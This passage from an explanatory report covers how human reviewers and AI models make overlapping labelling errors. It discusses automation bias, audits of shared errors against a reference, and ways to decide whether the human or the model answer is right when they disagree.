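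The comparison is observational. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Amoei and colleagues report a randomised trial in which physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a model gave them wrong recommendations, even after 20 hours of training on AI. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also drifted towards a model's suggested labels. That paper leaves open whether experts would resist better, but the trial suggests that expertise and training are not enough to prevent the problem.

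Xu and colleagues found a milder effect. They showed people the model's two most likely answers on items where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point rise could be due to chance. People did not get worse on the items the model got wrong, perhaps because their accuracy on those items was already low, at 28.4% without help.

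The practical remedy is to have reviewers answer the question before they see the teacher's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling facts about speakers in several languages, has annotators label the data first and shows them the model's labels only afterwards. Reviewing the model's labels is still useful, because they sometimes reflected clues that the annotators had missed, such as a remark implying that the speaker was a vegetarian.

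The same precaution applies to models. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

Answering from scratch takes longer than approving an answer, and for a long generated document it may be impossible. A compromise is to show reviewers evidence instead of the model's judgment. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten kinds of help for people who checked facts in AI-written sentences. People relied too much on the model when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, so a developer would need to retest it later.

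### Measuring overlap on the same items

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that hospitals could run before adopting a model, and it would work for a teacher model too. People answer a set of cases without seeing the model's answers, and the model answers the same cases from the same information. The auditors then score both against a verified reference and count how often both are right, only one is, and neither is.

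In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7%, so the overlap is 2.1 times what chance would produce, yet the correlation is only about 0.10. When errors are rare, a correlation that looks negligible can multiply the number that go undetected. Suppose a teacher model is wrong on 2% of yes/no labels and a reviewer on 5%. The reviewer would miss 1 of the teacher's 20 mistakes per 1,000 items if their errors were independent, and 4 if the correlation were 0.10.

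Rare errors also make overlap hard to measure. The paper suggests rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the chance level, and not approving it while the confidence interval includes that threshold. With the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent of the doctors' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The smaller audits rarely pass such a model because they would contain only about seven shared errors by chance, too few to distinguish from eight or nine.

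A spot check of 200 items can't establish that reviewers and a teacher model make mistakes independently, though it might reveal a very strong overlap. Planting the teacher's confirmed mistakes among the items to see whether reviewers catch them would make better use of reviewers' time.

### Knowing whose judgement to follow

A sceptic could still object that the human answers are useless. If only people are right on 12.7% of the items and only Sonnet is right on another 15.5%, someone has to know which answer to believe on each of those items. Always using the human answer would make the labels slightly worse.

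Attempts to automate this choice mostly support the sceptic. Shi and colleagues calculated that choosing perfectly would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. They then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Because they picked the best rules after seeing the test results, the true performance is probably slightly worse. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

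The main problem is that models are often confident when they are wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, so stated confidence is useful but far from reliable. On dangerous robot tasks, people could have corrected 39 errors where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A rule of consulting people only when the model's answers vary would miss all of these errors.

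Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on the subject of a question, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as that people are better at recognising social manipulation. A model that followed these rules scored about the same as the AI alone.

Using a model's confidence to decide when to rely on human answers has worked in at least one realistic case. Jain and colleagues had a model fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They measured its confidence by how often 50 separate attempts, each with its own web search, reached the same verdict, and this was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy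 to 89.3%, and letting people see the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

Training may also produce a better signal than human judgment. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained small models to predict which tier of journal had published a research idea. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of expert editors. Its confidence was higher when it was right, so people could judge the cases where its confidence was low. However, those people would be less accurate than the model on average, and a journal's tier is only a rough measure of an idea's quality.

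The objection is weaker when a developer doesn't have to choose between the answers automatically. When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and an expert, a search or a computer program can often find out which. Suppose an expert reviewed every disagreement on the test items used by Shi and colleagues, and always picked the right answer when only one side had it. The expert would fix about 12 of Sonnet's errors per 100 items with people as the second judge, and about 8 with Gemini. This would mean settling at least 27 disputes with people and 18 with Gemini, so the number of corrections per dispute is almost the same. Whether the extra corrections justify paying three people to answer every item depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do.

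Deleting the disputed items achieves much less. If people and Sonnet always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, deletion would raise label accuracy from 67% to about 72% but discard more than a quarter of the data. Some disputes also have no independent arbiter, because only the user can say which of two replies they preferred.
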